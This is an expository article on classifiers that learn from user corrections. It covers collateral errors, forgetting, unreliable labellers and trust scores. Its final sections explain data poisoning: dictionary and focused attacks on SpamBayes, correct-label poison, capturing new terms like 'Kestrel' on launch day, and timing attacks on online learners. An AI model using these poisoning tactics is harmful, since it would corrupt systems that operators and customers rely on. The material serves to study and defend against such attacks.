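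Another possible explanation is that context made a later sentence about SoCs easier to label than the first. In the same study, CitySpec correctly labelled "acoustic reflexes" as an entity, although the term was absent from its training data, because the sentence structure gave enough of a clue.

A better test would be to sign the user out, empty the cache, update the weights and then try new sentences about SoCs. Running the same sentences through the old model would show which ones it could already label.

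The study also includes a less successful case, in which a participant from law insisted on exact phrases, including words like "the", and had to keep correcting CitySpec to get them. Those corrections apparently didn't carry over from one requirement to the next. A store of terms and labels can record that "SoC" is a quantifier, but it has no obvious place for a general rule about where this user wants every phrase to begin.

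### One phrase with several labels

Even a classifier that perfectly remembers a term's label will make errors if the label depends on the sentence. Chen and colleagues found an example among their validator's mistakes. By their definitions, "shopping mall" is a quantifier in "occupancy of a shopping mall", because it gives the scope of the occupancy. It is a location in "noise level at a shopping mall", and it can be the entity in "the shopping mall of the commercial district".

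Suppose a user writes a rule about noise and clarifies that "shopping mall" is the location. A cache that matches only the phrase would label the mall a location in the occupancy rule too. Fine-tuning could do better, because the network processes the whole sentence and can learn that "at a shopping mall" usually marks a place. However, the new clarification adds only examples in which the mall is a location, so any examples with other labels have to come from the old data. Chen and colleagues didn't test how correcting one use of a phrase affects predictions for its other uses.

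The difficulty also arises with common phrases. In a rule about the average concentration of sulfur dioxide, "concentration" is the entity. If the writer changes the phrase to "the maximum level of the concentration", then "maximum level" becomes the entity and "concentration" becomes the quantifier. Many environmental rules mention concentrations, so a user who corrected that one sentence could affect the labels in many others.

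*COUNTERMEM* (2026) measured this kind of error directly, though not in text classifiers. It studied agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks) that store corrections from earlier attempts in memory. Some of its test tasks resembled a task for which the agent had a stored correction, but lacked the condition that made the correction appropriate. ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, retrieved some guidance on 88.2% of these tasks, and its rate of harmful use, meaning that the memory made the outcome worse, was 27.6%. The paper's own system had a harmful-use rate of 11.8% while retrieving guidance slightly more often (91.5%), so the improvement didn't come from retrieving less. Both systems' high retrieval rates also suggest that similarity is a poor guide to whether a correction applies. The mail router would have the same problem with a Kestrel refund.

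### Collateral change in a feedback memory

A feedback memory leaves the model's weights unchanged. Old predictions are safe if the memory is an exact lookup, but they can change if the model has to interpret what the memory returns.

The clearest evidence comes from TeachMe, the system in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*. It answers multiple-choice science questions and stores users' corrections as short English facts. For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five of these facts by a keyword search. It then generates small "proofs" for each possible answer, including some that must start from a retrieved fact, and chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof. In one transcript, a user teaches it that a penny is made of copper and that magnets don't attract copper, and it then correctly answers a question about a copper pan.

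The researchers first used a simulated user, which supplied a relevant fact for every practice question that TeachMe got wrong. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% overall, but it fell when the share of practice questions went from 20% to 30%. The researchers attribute such dips to distracting facts that lead to bad proofs of wrong answers.

The net gain was 22 questions out of 500, but the researchers report that 74 answers changed from wrong to right. If both figures describe the same comparison, about 52 answers must have changed from right to wrong, or one in seven of the 363 questions that TeachMe had answered correctly with an empty memory. The researchers examined 50 of the 74 improvements and found that in 12 of them, TeachMe had retrieved an irrelevant fact that shared words with the question and built an incoherent proof that happened to support the right answer.

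A smaller experiment used eight real users from the researchers' own institute. Each user taught TeachMe with five questions, and the researchers then tested it on 26 others. Of the 208 resulting answers, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for TeachMe, so only about 79 answers were right to begin with and could become wrong, which helps make this ratio look better than the simulated one.

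One fact from a user fixed one of TeachMe's answers but caused an error in another. "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate" helped TeachMe correctly answer a question about how some birds find locations, for which it had previously chosen "eggs". TeachMe also retrieved the fact for a question about which animal uses gills to breathe water. It had correctly chosen salmon before, with penguins scoring almost as high. The fact was irrelevant to this question, but including it shifted the scores slightly, and TeachMe switched to penguins. The user's fact was true and useful, and a reviewer would be unlikely to guess that it would affect a question about gills.

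More often, a stored fact had no effect. In a sample of 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong, the fact it needed was in memory in 38 cases, and in 27 of those the search failed to find it. A correction can also fail after it reaches the model. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that process their documents in advance and reuse the results. Unless those results were carefully rebuilt, the systems repeated outdated facts on most test items, even when given the correction. Wording the update to name the question it answered helped a lot, but this worked nearly as well for false updates as for true ones.

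Accuracy alone can't show whether a classifier is using its memory. Nti, in *Protected QL-Memory*, built a document classifier that writes a table of numbers as it processes each text and consults the table before choosing a label. The table holds information about the current document and not past corrections, so his results say nothing about how well corrections work. His method is useful, however. In a purpose-built test of the memory, the classifier scored over 99% using each document's own table and about 13% when Nti swapped the tables between documents, which is close to chance. The memory clearly worked. Yet when he swapped the tables during the real task of classifying news stories and reviews, or replaced them with zeros, the average macro-F1 on each dataset changed by less than 0.002. The classifier was getting its answers elsewhere. (Macro-F1 is an overall score, so some individual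 labels may still have changed.)

An operator can test whether a correction caused a prediction by deleting the correction from memory and checking whether the prediction reverts. In the "SoC" episode, deleting the cache entry would have done much to show what CitySpec had learned.

Corrections to the bank's document classifier can also change other predictions, but in a different way. Tian and colleagues use each correction to update a record of which categories the system confuses. Once confusion between two categories passes a threshold, the system collects words that distinguish them and adds these words to the language model's prompt whenever the pair comes up again. A correction to one invoice can therefore affect documents that look nothing like it, as long as the system is choosing between the same two categories. This probably helps on average, since the overall score improved, but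 the bank doesn't allow publication of results for each category, so outsiders can't see whether any category got worse.

### Forgetting after a weight update

Training a neural network on new data can make it lose old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually measure it as the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), for example, trains models on ten biomedical tasks, one after another, and subtracts each task's accuracy after the last task from its accuracy just after the model learned it.

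Training a classifier on new data can greatly reduce its performance on what it learned earlier. In *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026) trained a version of BERT on a series of text classification tasks without reusing old data. In one experiment, the model learned to recognise 25 kinds of request to a home assistant, such as setting an alarm or playing music, in five successive groups of five. They compared six methods designed to limit forgetting, including their own. Average performance on the earlier groups fell by between 62 and 86 F1 points out of 100, depending on the method.

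In the other experiment, the labels stayed the same and only the topic changed. The model sorted clients' remarks in counselling sessions into three types, first for one topic, such as alcohol, and then for others. It lost about 12 points on the earlier topics with ordinary training, and between 3 and 8 with the six methods.

The contrast makes sense because a model that trains only on new labels sees no examples in which an old label is correct, so training pushes it to stop using the old ones. The counselling experiment is the better comparison for the Kestrel correction and CitySpec's new terms, which leave the list of labels unchanged. Adding a category to the bank's system would be more like the home assistant experiment. But both experiments used whole datasets of new examples and no old ones, and a system that mixes a few corrections into its original data should forget much less.

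The same new data can improve or worsen a classifier's other predictions, depending on how long and how hard the developers train on it. *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. Six passes through questions from the website Quora improved precision on Quora questions by 22% but reduced it by 8% on medical questions. With gentler training, precision on the medical questions rose by 4% instead.

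The closest measurement for updates as small as a user's correction comes from photographs. *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025) describes an app in which the user taps a misidentified object and supplies the right name. The system compares each new image with a stored prototype for every class, and a correction adjusts the prototypes. On a set of food photographs, one labelled example per class fixed 51.1% of the errors, with what the researchers call minimal forgetting. A conventional final layer with adjustable weights was about as accurate before correction, but its mistakes were harder to correct. Whether this holds for text is an open question, because the right label for a phrase like "shopping mall" depends on the surrounding sentence, unlike the label for a photograph of a dish.

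*MedCL-Bench* notes that methods that give each task its own set of weights can bring forgetting close to zero. However, Suresh and colleagues point out that many such methods need to know which task an input belongs to. A router with separate weights for Kestrel would first have to work out whether each mail was about Kestrel.

A model can lose accuracy on a task and still retain the knowledge behind it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt restored a language model's lost abilities, and in which brief training on a few old examples reversed the damage. An operator may therefore not need to retrain from scratch, although customers' mail can still go to the wrong team before the repair is made.

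### Damage that a narrow test misses

Small updates can also do damage as they accumulate. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) applied 1,000 edits, one after another, to two language models using several editing methods. In three of the five combinations of model and method, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell to between 21% and 28%, where guessing would score 25%. The edits still succeeded 100% of the time throughout, and the locality test, which used facts close to the edited ones, showed nothing unusual. The researchers ran one method with less data than its published setting calls for, which may have contributed to one of the three drops.

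*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found problems with the edits. Its test was meant to resemble real use, with up to 1,000 sequential edits per dataset. Retention averaged 9.3% for all the methods but one, which reached 40.5%, and average locality was 21.3%. These methods rewrite weights to insert single facts, which is more drastic than fine-tuning a classifier on a mixture of old and new mail, so the figures shouldn't be read as a forecast for CitySpec or the router. But if the router's operator checks locality only on mails that resemble the Kestrel one, a general decline could still go unnoticed for a long time.

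*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied "negative flips", cases that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong despite a better overall score. It tested whether signals that take little compute, such as the model's confidence and how far the update had moved its output, could predict these flips, and none worked universally. Rather than recheck only the old answers that such a signal flags, the router's operator would do better to keep a broad sample of old mails with known labels, including plenty that have nothing to do with Kestrel, and rerun all of them after each update.

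## Mistaken corrections and unreliable users

A classifier that learns from its users can get worse without anyone attacking it, because people mislabel things by accident. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people sorting spam from legitimate mail. The best filters of the time, trained on accurate labels, got less than 0.5% wrong. A "report spam" button may produce even worse labels, because the filter treats any message the user didn't report as legitimate.

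Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that mistaken feedback could harm or even break leading spam filters. They modified the filters to tolerate errors. This worked when the errors were uniformly random, but real users' errors remained a difficult problem.

### Random and consistent mistakes

Random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 100 mails to the Kestrel router contain the word "login", 60 about billing and 40 about outages. If users mislabel 20% of each kind, 12 billing mails are labeled "outage" and 8 outage mails are labeled "billing". The router trains on 56 billing labels and 44 outage labels, so it still learns that "login" is more common in billing mail.

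Suppose the users again make 20 mistakes, but all 20 are billing mails marked "outage" because one worker believes login problems always belong to the outage team. The router then trains on 40 billing labels and 60 outage labels, and learns the opposite.

The gap between random errors and errors concentrated on one label widens when there are more labels. With seven queues, if users mislabeled 60 of 100 refund requests at random, each wrong queue would get only about ten, while billing, the correct queue, would get 40. If all 60 went to the same wrong queue, it would get more requests than billing.

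Real mistakes often lean one way. Cormack and Kołcz used 80,476 messages that web volunteers had labelled and that the organisers of a spam-filtering competition had labelled more carefully. Measured against the organisers' labels, the volunteers marked 10.5% of the legitimate messages as spam, but only 4.2% of the spam as legitimate. (They were reading strangers' mail, which probably made the job harder.)

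Whether a mistake counts as random also depends on what the classifier can learn. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained new filters entirely on the verdicts of a commercial filter that missed 6.64% of spam. A naive Bayes filter, which counts words or short strings of characters much as Robinson's method does, missed only 0.29% at the same rate of false alarms. A logistic regression filter, a type of linear classifier, missed 5.98% because it reproduced most of the commercial filter's mistakes, while naive Bayes averaged them out. But when the labels came from another filter, SpamAssassin, naive Bayes missed more spam (18.86%) than SpamAssassin itself did (16.70%).

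Averaging also needs many labels, and a new term has few. Under Robinson's formula, one mistaken "billing" label would lower the score for "Kestrel" from 0.5 to 0.25, and the next correct label would only bring it back to 0.5.

### Reliable, noisy and confused users

Lockhart and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake using three kinds of simulated user:

- A reliable user always gives the true label.
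- A noisy user picks a label at random from the full list.
- A confused user follows a fixed but mistaken rule, such as always giving one category's label to documents from another.

They used 2,335 messages from four internet newsgroups and 6,103 Reuters news articles in ten categories. They ran the ten-stage loop described earlier with five users and a naive Bayes classifier, repeated each trial 100 times and averaged the results. They compared their method with a classifier that treated all users as reliable and with one that was given a list of the reliable users and ignored the rest.

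One noisy user among the five barely affected even the classifier that trusted every user. This fits Cormack and Mojdeh's remark that 5% noise hardly affects naive Bayes, although the error rate here was higher, at about 15% of the newsgroup labels. The damage became obvious only when most users were noisy, and it was worst on the Reuters articles with four noisy users out of five.

One confused user did so much damage that the researchers didn't test two. On the newsgroups, this user labelled all medical messages as computer graphics and all space messages as Middle East politics, but labelled the other two groups correctly. The confused user did more harm than a noisy user choosing among the four labels at random, despite being right about 49% of the time rather than 25%. On Reuters, the confused user again did much more damage, although the two had nearly the same accuracy, about 11% for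 the confused user and 10% for a noisy one.

### Scoring users by their agreement with the classifier

Lockhart and colleagues tried to identify the bad users with a trust score, a running estimate of how reliable one user's corrections are:

trust score = labels on which the user and the classifier agreed / labels the user gave

The classifier predicts a label for each document before it receives the user's label, so the system can compute the score without the true labels. It trains only on labels from users whose scores are high enough. In the tests with noisy users, the cut-off was 0.3 and there was a burn-in period. The system accepted everybody's labels until after the third stage, so that the classifier could improve before the system used its predictions to exclude anyone. In the tests with a confused user, the system had no burn-in and accepted labels only from users whose scores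 were above the group average.

When four of the five users were noisy, the 0.3 cut-off clearly beat the classifier that trusted everyone in the later stages on Reuters, but on the newsgroups the gain was within the error bars. The number of labels may explain some of this difference. A user who picks at random from ten labels will agree with the classifier about 10% of the time, far below the cut-off. With four labels, the rate is 25%, and a noisy user could easily pass 0.3 by chance.

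The average cut-off worked well against the confused user. On both datasets it immediately beat the classifier that learned from every user, and on Reuters it matched the classifier that was given the users' true reliability. On the newsgroups it did worse than that second classifier, and in some runs it did worse than learning from everyone. The researchers suspect that the classifier's early mistakes conflicted with reliable users' corrections, which pushed those users' scores below the average. The classifier would then have stopped learning from them, leaving it less chance of correcting those mistakes. An average cut-off also has to reject somebody, even when every user is excellent, because they can't all score above average.

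Lockhart and colleagues suggest using the scores to help people as well. A new employee who misunderstands a category might only need to read its definition.

### How the Kestrel expert gets filtered out

Users correct a classifier because they disagree with it, so a trust score based on agreement with the classifier penalises anyone who teaches it something new.

Suppose the mail router has been running for a year when the company launches Kestrel and hires a specialist to support it. There are only two labels, so a user who chose at random would score about 0.5, and the operator has set the cut-off at 0.6. The specialist correctly labels all 40 mails in her first batch. Sixteen are about older products, and the router gave those the same labels she did. The other 24 report Kestrel outages, and the router labelled every one "billing".

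Her trust score is 16/40, or 0.4, so the system discards all 40 labels. Nobody else handles Kestrel mail, so the router learns nothing about the product and makes the same mistakes in the next batch. If the mix of mail stays the same, so does her score. Her four colleagues are equally accurate but score 0.9 because the router gets 90% of their mail right. Someone who approved every label without reading the mail would score 1. The average for her and her colleagues is 0.8, so the average cut-off would reject her too.

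A longer history would have protected her. With 400 earlier labels and 90% agreement, her score after the Kestrel batch would be 376/440, or 0.85, and the router would accept her corrections. But a patient attacker could build up the same history by labelling ordinary mail honestly. He could then submit 199 false labels, all contradicting the router, before his score fell to 0.6. He might be able to submit more, because once the router had learned some of the false labels, its predictions would start to match his.

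The operator could give each new user a separate burn-in period. This would let the specialist's first corrections through, but also those from any other new account. Testing users on mails whose labels somebody else has checked would be safer, because their scores would no longer depend on the router's predictions. However, somebody would have to check those mails, and the sample would have to include Kestrel.

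*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) describes a method that estimates each worker's quality from disagreement with the current model, retrains the model using those estimates, and then repeats both steps. It works with only one label per example, and it helped in tests on images with both simulated and real labellers. If an early model misjudges a worker, the estimate of that worker's quality may be corrected as the model improves. This would be harder for the Kestrel specialist, because the router would have to learn about Kestrel from her corrections before it could rate them as correct.

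### Asking several people

An alternative is to compare users with each other by majority voting, which gives each email the label that most users chose. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) points out that this assumes all users are equally reliable.

Dawid-Skene estimation, a statistical method from 1979, does not make that assumption. It estimates a confusion matrix for each user, which is a table showing how often the user gives each label when a particular label is correct. The method starts with provisional labels, such as those chosen by majority vote, and uses them to estimate the matrices. It then uses the matrices to work out better labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

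Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, whatever the true label. The first marks a mail "outage" and the other two mark it "billing". Majority voting chooses billing. If the two labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of outage under Dawid-Skene are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so the mail is 80% likely to be about an outage. The method can even learn from a confused user. Someone who always swaps billing and outage is wrong every time, but once the system knows this, it can recover the right answer by swapping the labels back.

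The system needs several users to label the same mails before it can estimate how reliable each user is. Suppose one worker marks 30 of 100 mails "outage". Her file of corrections would be the same whether there were 30 outages and she recognised them all, or there were 20 and she caught 18 but also mislabelled 12 billing mails.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) examines when unknown error rates can be recovered in problems with two labels. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent observed frequencies gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Each user has two unknown error rates, one for each true label, and the share of mails that are really outages is also unknown. With *K* users, there are therefore 2*K* + 1 unknowns, and the users' combined answers provide 2^*K* − 1 independent frequencies.

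| Users labelling each mail | Observed frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Labels from one or two users are generally not enough to estimate how often each user is wrong when the true labels are unknown. Three users can be enough if their labels carry some information and their mistakes are independent given the true label. The system must also assume that at least one designated user is right more often than chance, since otherwise swapping the meanings of the two labels would fit the data equally well. Hanada and Futami show that two users can be enough if the classifier's scores divide the mails into two groups with different proportions of each label, which provides six frequencies for estimating six unknowns.

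Collecting thousands more labels from a shared mailbox doesn't help if each mail still has only one label. The operator could have three people label each mail in a sample, at three times the labour. Spam filters can get several labels more easily because spammers send similar messages to many people. Cloudmark, which says its service filters spam for some 180 million people, scores the users who report spam by their past agreement and disagreement with other recipients. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes a similar reputation system designed to withstand malicious users. Neither system would help the Kestrel specialist unless somebody else who understood the product saw the same mails.

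Comparing users with each other doesn't guarantee a useful trust score, either. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that sorts product names from shop receipts for price statistics. Each labeller starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, staying between 0 and 2. In a simulation, these weights barely improved on majority voting, while the Dawid-Skene method recovered the labels much better and produced a better classifier.

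The weights fail to separate excellent labellers from mediocre ones because they saturate. If a labeller agrees with the vote 95% of the time, their weight rises by 0.09 per item on average and reaches the upper limit of 2 after about 11 items. If they agree 60% of the time, it rises by only 0.02 per item, but eventually it also stays near 2 most of the time, so the system treats both labellers almost alike.

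### Users who are too busy to answer

Counting silence as agreement can mislead the system even when each mail has several users. Lockhart and colleagues designed SURF (Selective Use of useR Feedback) to address this problem. It extends the Dawid-Skene model by treating the classifier as another fallible user and estimating how often each human user is too busy to respond.

The estimate comes from mails on which the router is probably wrong. Suppose other users' corrections suggest that the router's label has only a 10% chance of being right on a certain group of mails. An attentive user should leave about 10% of those labels alone. A user with busyness ε leaves a larger share,

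ε + (1 − ε) × 0.1

so if the user left 64% of them alone, ε is 0.6. SURF uses this figure to decide how much the user's silence means. If a user never makes mistakes and is never busy, silence proves that the router was right. If the same user is busy 60% of the time, silence is certain when the router is right and 60% likely when it is wrong, so it raises the odds in the router's favour by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

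Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF on the labels of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, repeating each test ten times. They simulated both the users and the classifier, so they could set the classifier's error rate. In one test, the classifier was wrong 75% of the time, while the 15 users who saw each image were wrong 25% of the time and busy 60% of the time. SURF recovered 91.8% of the true labels, compared with 29.6% for majority voting and 27.9% for Dawid-Skene.

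The scores are low because about nine of the 15 users are too busy to object when the classifier mislabels an image. Of the other six, between four and five give the right label. The classifier's label therefore wins the vote by roughly two to one, and majority voting does little better than the classifier's own 25%. When nobody was busy, Dawid-Skene recovered essentially all the labels in the same test.

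SURF can also do worse than the older methods. When the users were wrong 75% of the time and never busy, and the classifier was wrong only 25% of the time, SURF recovered 57.6% of the labels, majority voting 71.7%, and Dawid-Skene essentially all of them. The researchers think SURF misjudged how busy the users were. They tested it only with five or more users per image and measured only whether it recovered the labels, without training a new classifier on the results.

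*LADDER* (2026) also found that missing feedback can matter more than wrong feedback. It used feedback on individual answers to identify a language model's strong subjects. Across 18 models, correcting the wrong feedback raised the average score for this task from 0.852 to 0.886, and filling in the missing feedback as well raised it to 1.000. Methods that allowed for unreliable feedback didn't always beat simple counting. With one model, a method that estimates the labeller's ability and the item's difficulty scored 0.724, against 0.874 for a simpler method.

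### Mistakes that users share

Dawid-Skene and SURF both assume that users make mistakes independently, apart from the effect of busyness in SURF. The volunteers' spam labels suggest that this is often false, apparently because most people misjudge certain messages. Cormack and Kołcz took two volunteer labels for each of their 80,476 messages, and both labels contradicted the organisers' on 1,467. Given how often volunteers mislabelled each class, independent mistakes would have produced only about 460 such messages. Some of the 1,467 may be the organisers' errors, but if the organisers' error rate was about 0.5%, as Cormack and Kołcz suppose, those errors would account for only about 400.

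A third volunteer would often make the same mistake on those messages, and the vote would then look unanimous. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share, and recommends checking a sample of cases separately. If all but one of the support workers thought Kestrel was a subscription plan, they would send messages about its outages to billing, and the one who knew better would appear unreliable.

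Users can disagree about a label without either being mistaken. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studied messages that one person could reasonably consider spam and another could reasonably want, such as some newsletters. Even an ideal filter will disappoint some users on this mail unless it accounts for individual preferences. The router has a similar problem when a customer writes, "Kestrel is down again, so please refund last month." Two careful workers could send that mail to different teams, and a trust score based on agreement would fall for at least one of them.

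## Malicious corrections: how poisoning works and how much it takes

The confused user in Lockhart and colleagues' simulation did a lot of damage unintentionally. An attacker can choose errors for their effect and watch how the classifier responds before trying again.

### Kinds of attack

Some attackers want to affect a few chosen inputs, such as mail from one company. This is targeted poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower overall accuracy. Attackers also differ in the error they want to cause, since a spam filter can let harmful mail through or block harmless mail. Nelson and colleagues classify attacks on spam filters in both ways, which gives four combinations:

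| | Harmful mail gets through | Harmless mail gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A spammer gets the filter to accept one advertising campaign | A contractor keeps a rival's bid out of the client's inbox |
| Indiscriminate | Spammers get the filter to accept more spam of every kind | An attacker makes the filter block so much good mail that the victim turns it off |

An attacker can benefit from making a spam filter block harmless mail, because a victim who turns off the filter in response will see all the spam. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) investigates a targeted version of this attack in online elections, in which the attacker gets a voter's spam filter to suppress messages from the voting system. Most attacks that disrupt a voting service are easy to detect, but this one is harder to notice because the messages disappear silently.

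The mail router has no "harmful" label, so its errors differ only in which kind of message goes to which wrong team. An attacker might want it to send outage reports to billing, or billing complaints to the outage team.

Published classifications sometimes use the same terms differently. Nelson and colleagues call blocking harmless mail an "availability" violation and letting harmful mail through an "integrity" violation. In a presentation of NIST's categories, Vassilev uses "availability" for attacks that disrupt access to the model and "integrity" for attacks that cause incorrect output. Making a filter block an email containing a rival's bid violates availability in the older scheme, but fits better under integrity in NIST's because the filter keeps working for other mail.

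An attacker's options also depend on what he controls. Vassilev lists control of the training data, the model and the source code, along with the ability to query the model. A user with a correction button can usually query the model, and he controls a small share of the training data. He may control only the text, like a spammer whose recipients choose the labels, only the labels, like a dishonest support worker handling customers' messages, or both, if he has accounts on both sides. Timing matters when the classifier learns continuously, and extra accounts help when the operator limits how much any one user can contribute.

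### Poison with a correct label

Nelson and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in 2008, when it had over 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation would regularly retrain the filter on everyone's mail. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always treated his messages as spam in training.

The attack messages were spam, so labeling them as spam was correct. But the attacker had filled them with words that also occur in legitimate mail. SpamBayes counts words, so each attack message raised the spam scores of the words it contained, and later legitimate messages with those words looked more like spam. Users therefore poison the filter when they honestly and accurately report such attack messages as spam.

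Trust scores and majority votes don't help against this attack. The user who reports the message deserves a high trust score, and if three colleagues check her label, all three should agree with it.

The mail router has the same weakness. Suppose a customer sends three billing questions and mentions Kestrel in each, although the questions have nothing to do with that product. The support workers correctly label all three "billing". Under Robinson's count formula, the score for "Kestrel" falls from a neutral 0.5 to 0.125, so the word counts as strong evidence of a billing question. The next report of a Kestrel outage is then more likely to go to the wrong team.

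### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues' indiscriminate attack is called a dictionary attack because the messages contain a huge list of words. The attacker needs to know little about the victim's mail beyond its language. The researchers tried a dictionary of 98,568 English words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, which also covers slang and common misspellings.

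The researchers tested both lists on SpamBayes with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on real mail. Adding 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, about 1% of the training mail, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. They judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings in the Usenet list.

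The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were very long. The researchers report that 204 messages using the Usenet list contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar pieces of text) as all the original mail. The attacker therefore supplied 2% of the messages but about 86% of the tokens. With 1% of the messages, the attacker would have supplied roughly three-quarters of the tokens. The result doesn't mean that 1% of users' corrections can ruin any classifier. A support worker who changes the label on an ordinary nine-word mail has far less influence than one of these messages.

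### The focused attack

In the targeted version, which Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, the attacker knows something about the message he wants to block. For example, a contractor who expects a rival to bid can guess that the bid will contain the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. He sends spam containing those names so that the filter learns to associate them with spam.

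The researchers trained a filter on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and chose 20 legitimate messages as targets. They varied the attacker's chance of guessing each word in a target. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance, the filter misclassified 32% of them. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so one of these figures must be wrong.

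The attack can work with a minority of the words because it affects guessed and unguessed words unequally. The scores of guessed words typically rose sharply, while the others fell only slightly. Focused attacks also need far less text than dictionary attacks, and they can leave the rest of the victim's mail almost untouched. (RONI, a defence that the researchers propose in the same paper, tests a message's effect before the filter trains on it.)

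### Why new terms are easier to capture

The size of an attack matters less than how much honest evidence it has to outweigh. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing a word that had previously appeared only in legitimate mail. Robinson's formula, with the starting values he suggests, gives these spam scores:

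| Legitimate messages that contained the word | Spam score before the attack | Spam score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |

The same attack makes a rare name look like near-certain evidence of spam but leaves a very common word looking legitimate. SpamBayes uses at most 150 tokens from each message, those with scores furthest from 0.5, so a rare name scoring 0.99 is likely to affect the result.

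The number of mails an attacker needs to capture a word rises in proportion to the number of honest mails that contain it. Suppose a word has appeared in *h* honest mails, all about billing, and the two labels stay equally common overall. With Robinson's starting values, the word needs *h* outage mails to reach a score of 0.5, and 3*h* + 1 to reach 0.75. That is why "Kestrel" needed only one outage mail and "invoice" needed 301. If "Kestrel" had already appeared in three billing mails, it would have needed ten.

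The same calculation works in the other direction, so a saboteur who wants to hide Kestrel outages would do best to start on launch day, when a single false "billing" label lowers the word's score to 0.25. If ten honest outage reports arrived first, he would need 31 false labels to reach that score. The first few corrections about a new product therefore deserve more scrutiny than later ones, even though the router also needs them most urgently.

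A long history protects a word from malicious corrections in a counting classifier, but not under the passive-aggressive update. It also doesn't help in a feedback memory that keeps only the latest answer for each term, because one false entry can replace a correct one that users have confirmed a hundred times.

Even in a counting classifier, each word is protected separately. An attacker who can't change the score of "invoice" may still be able to misroute an invoice by changing the scores of the customer's name and a new product code. This helps explain why names are useful in the focused attack.

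### Attacks on a classifier that keeps learning

If a classifier learns online, an attacker can submit a correction, see what changes and use that to choose the next one. An attacker who poisons a fixed training set has to prepare the messages before training starts.

Feedback can be valuable to an attacker. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), by Graham-Cumming, a developer of the mail filter POPFile, describes two of his attempts to get spam past the filter by adding random words. Without feedback, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. When he could tell which messages had arrived, he eventually found a small set of words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 messages to one user. He considered this impractical, and users could cut off the feedback by turning off remote images in their mail. A malicious support worker has an easier task because he can see the router's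 labels on his screen.

The order of corrections can also matter. Suppose the router receives two mails in which "Kestrel" is the only informative word, and users label one "outage" and the other "billing". If the two labels are equally common overall, a counting classifier ends with a score of 0.5 whichever mail comes first. The passive-aggressive update sets the word's weight to +1 after the outage correction and −1 after the billing correction, so the later correction determines the final weight, and a saboteur would want to submit his last.

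### Choosing when to attack

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, examine order systematically. They study a linear classifier that updates its weights after each example by online gradient descent:

**w**ₜ₊₁ = **w**ₜ − *η*ₜ(∇*ℓ*ₜ + *λ***w**ₜ)

Here **w**ₜ is the list of weights at step *t*, and ∇*ℓ*ₜ is the direction in which the error on the current example rises fastest. Each update moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the step size *η*ₜ. The *λ***w**ₜ term shrinks the existing weights slightly at each step, so the influence of old examples fades.

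Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two settings. In the semi-online setting, only the final classifier matters, so the attacker tries to maximise its error. A router that learns from corrections all week but starts using the new weights only on Friday would fit this setting. In the fully online setting, every intermediate classifier is in use, and the attacker tries to maximise the sum of their errors. A router that updates after each correction is fully online, because each version handles customers' mail.

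The best time to attack depended on the setting and the step size. In the semi-online setting, if the steps stayed constant or shrank slowly, attacks with flexible timing concentrated on the end of the stream. In the fully online setting, they generally started early, since an early error could affect many later versions of the classifier. If the steps shrank fast, the beginning was best in both settings, because later examples could barely move the weights. Classifiers with fast-shrinking steps were also the most vulnerable, and the semi-online setting was easier to attack than the fully online one. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that in both cases the classifier relied too heavily on a few examples. They suggest averaging the weights from many recent steps, but did not test this.

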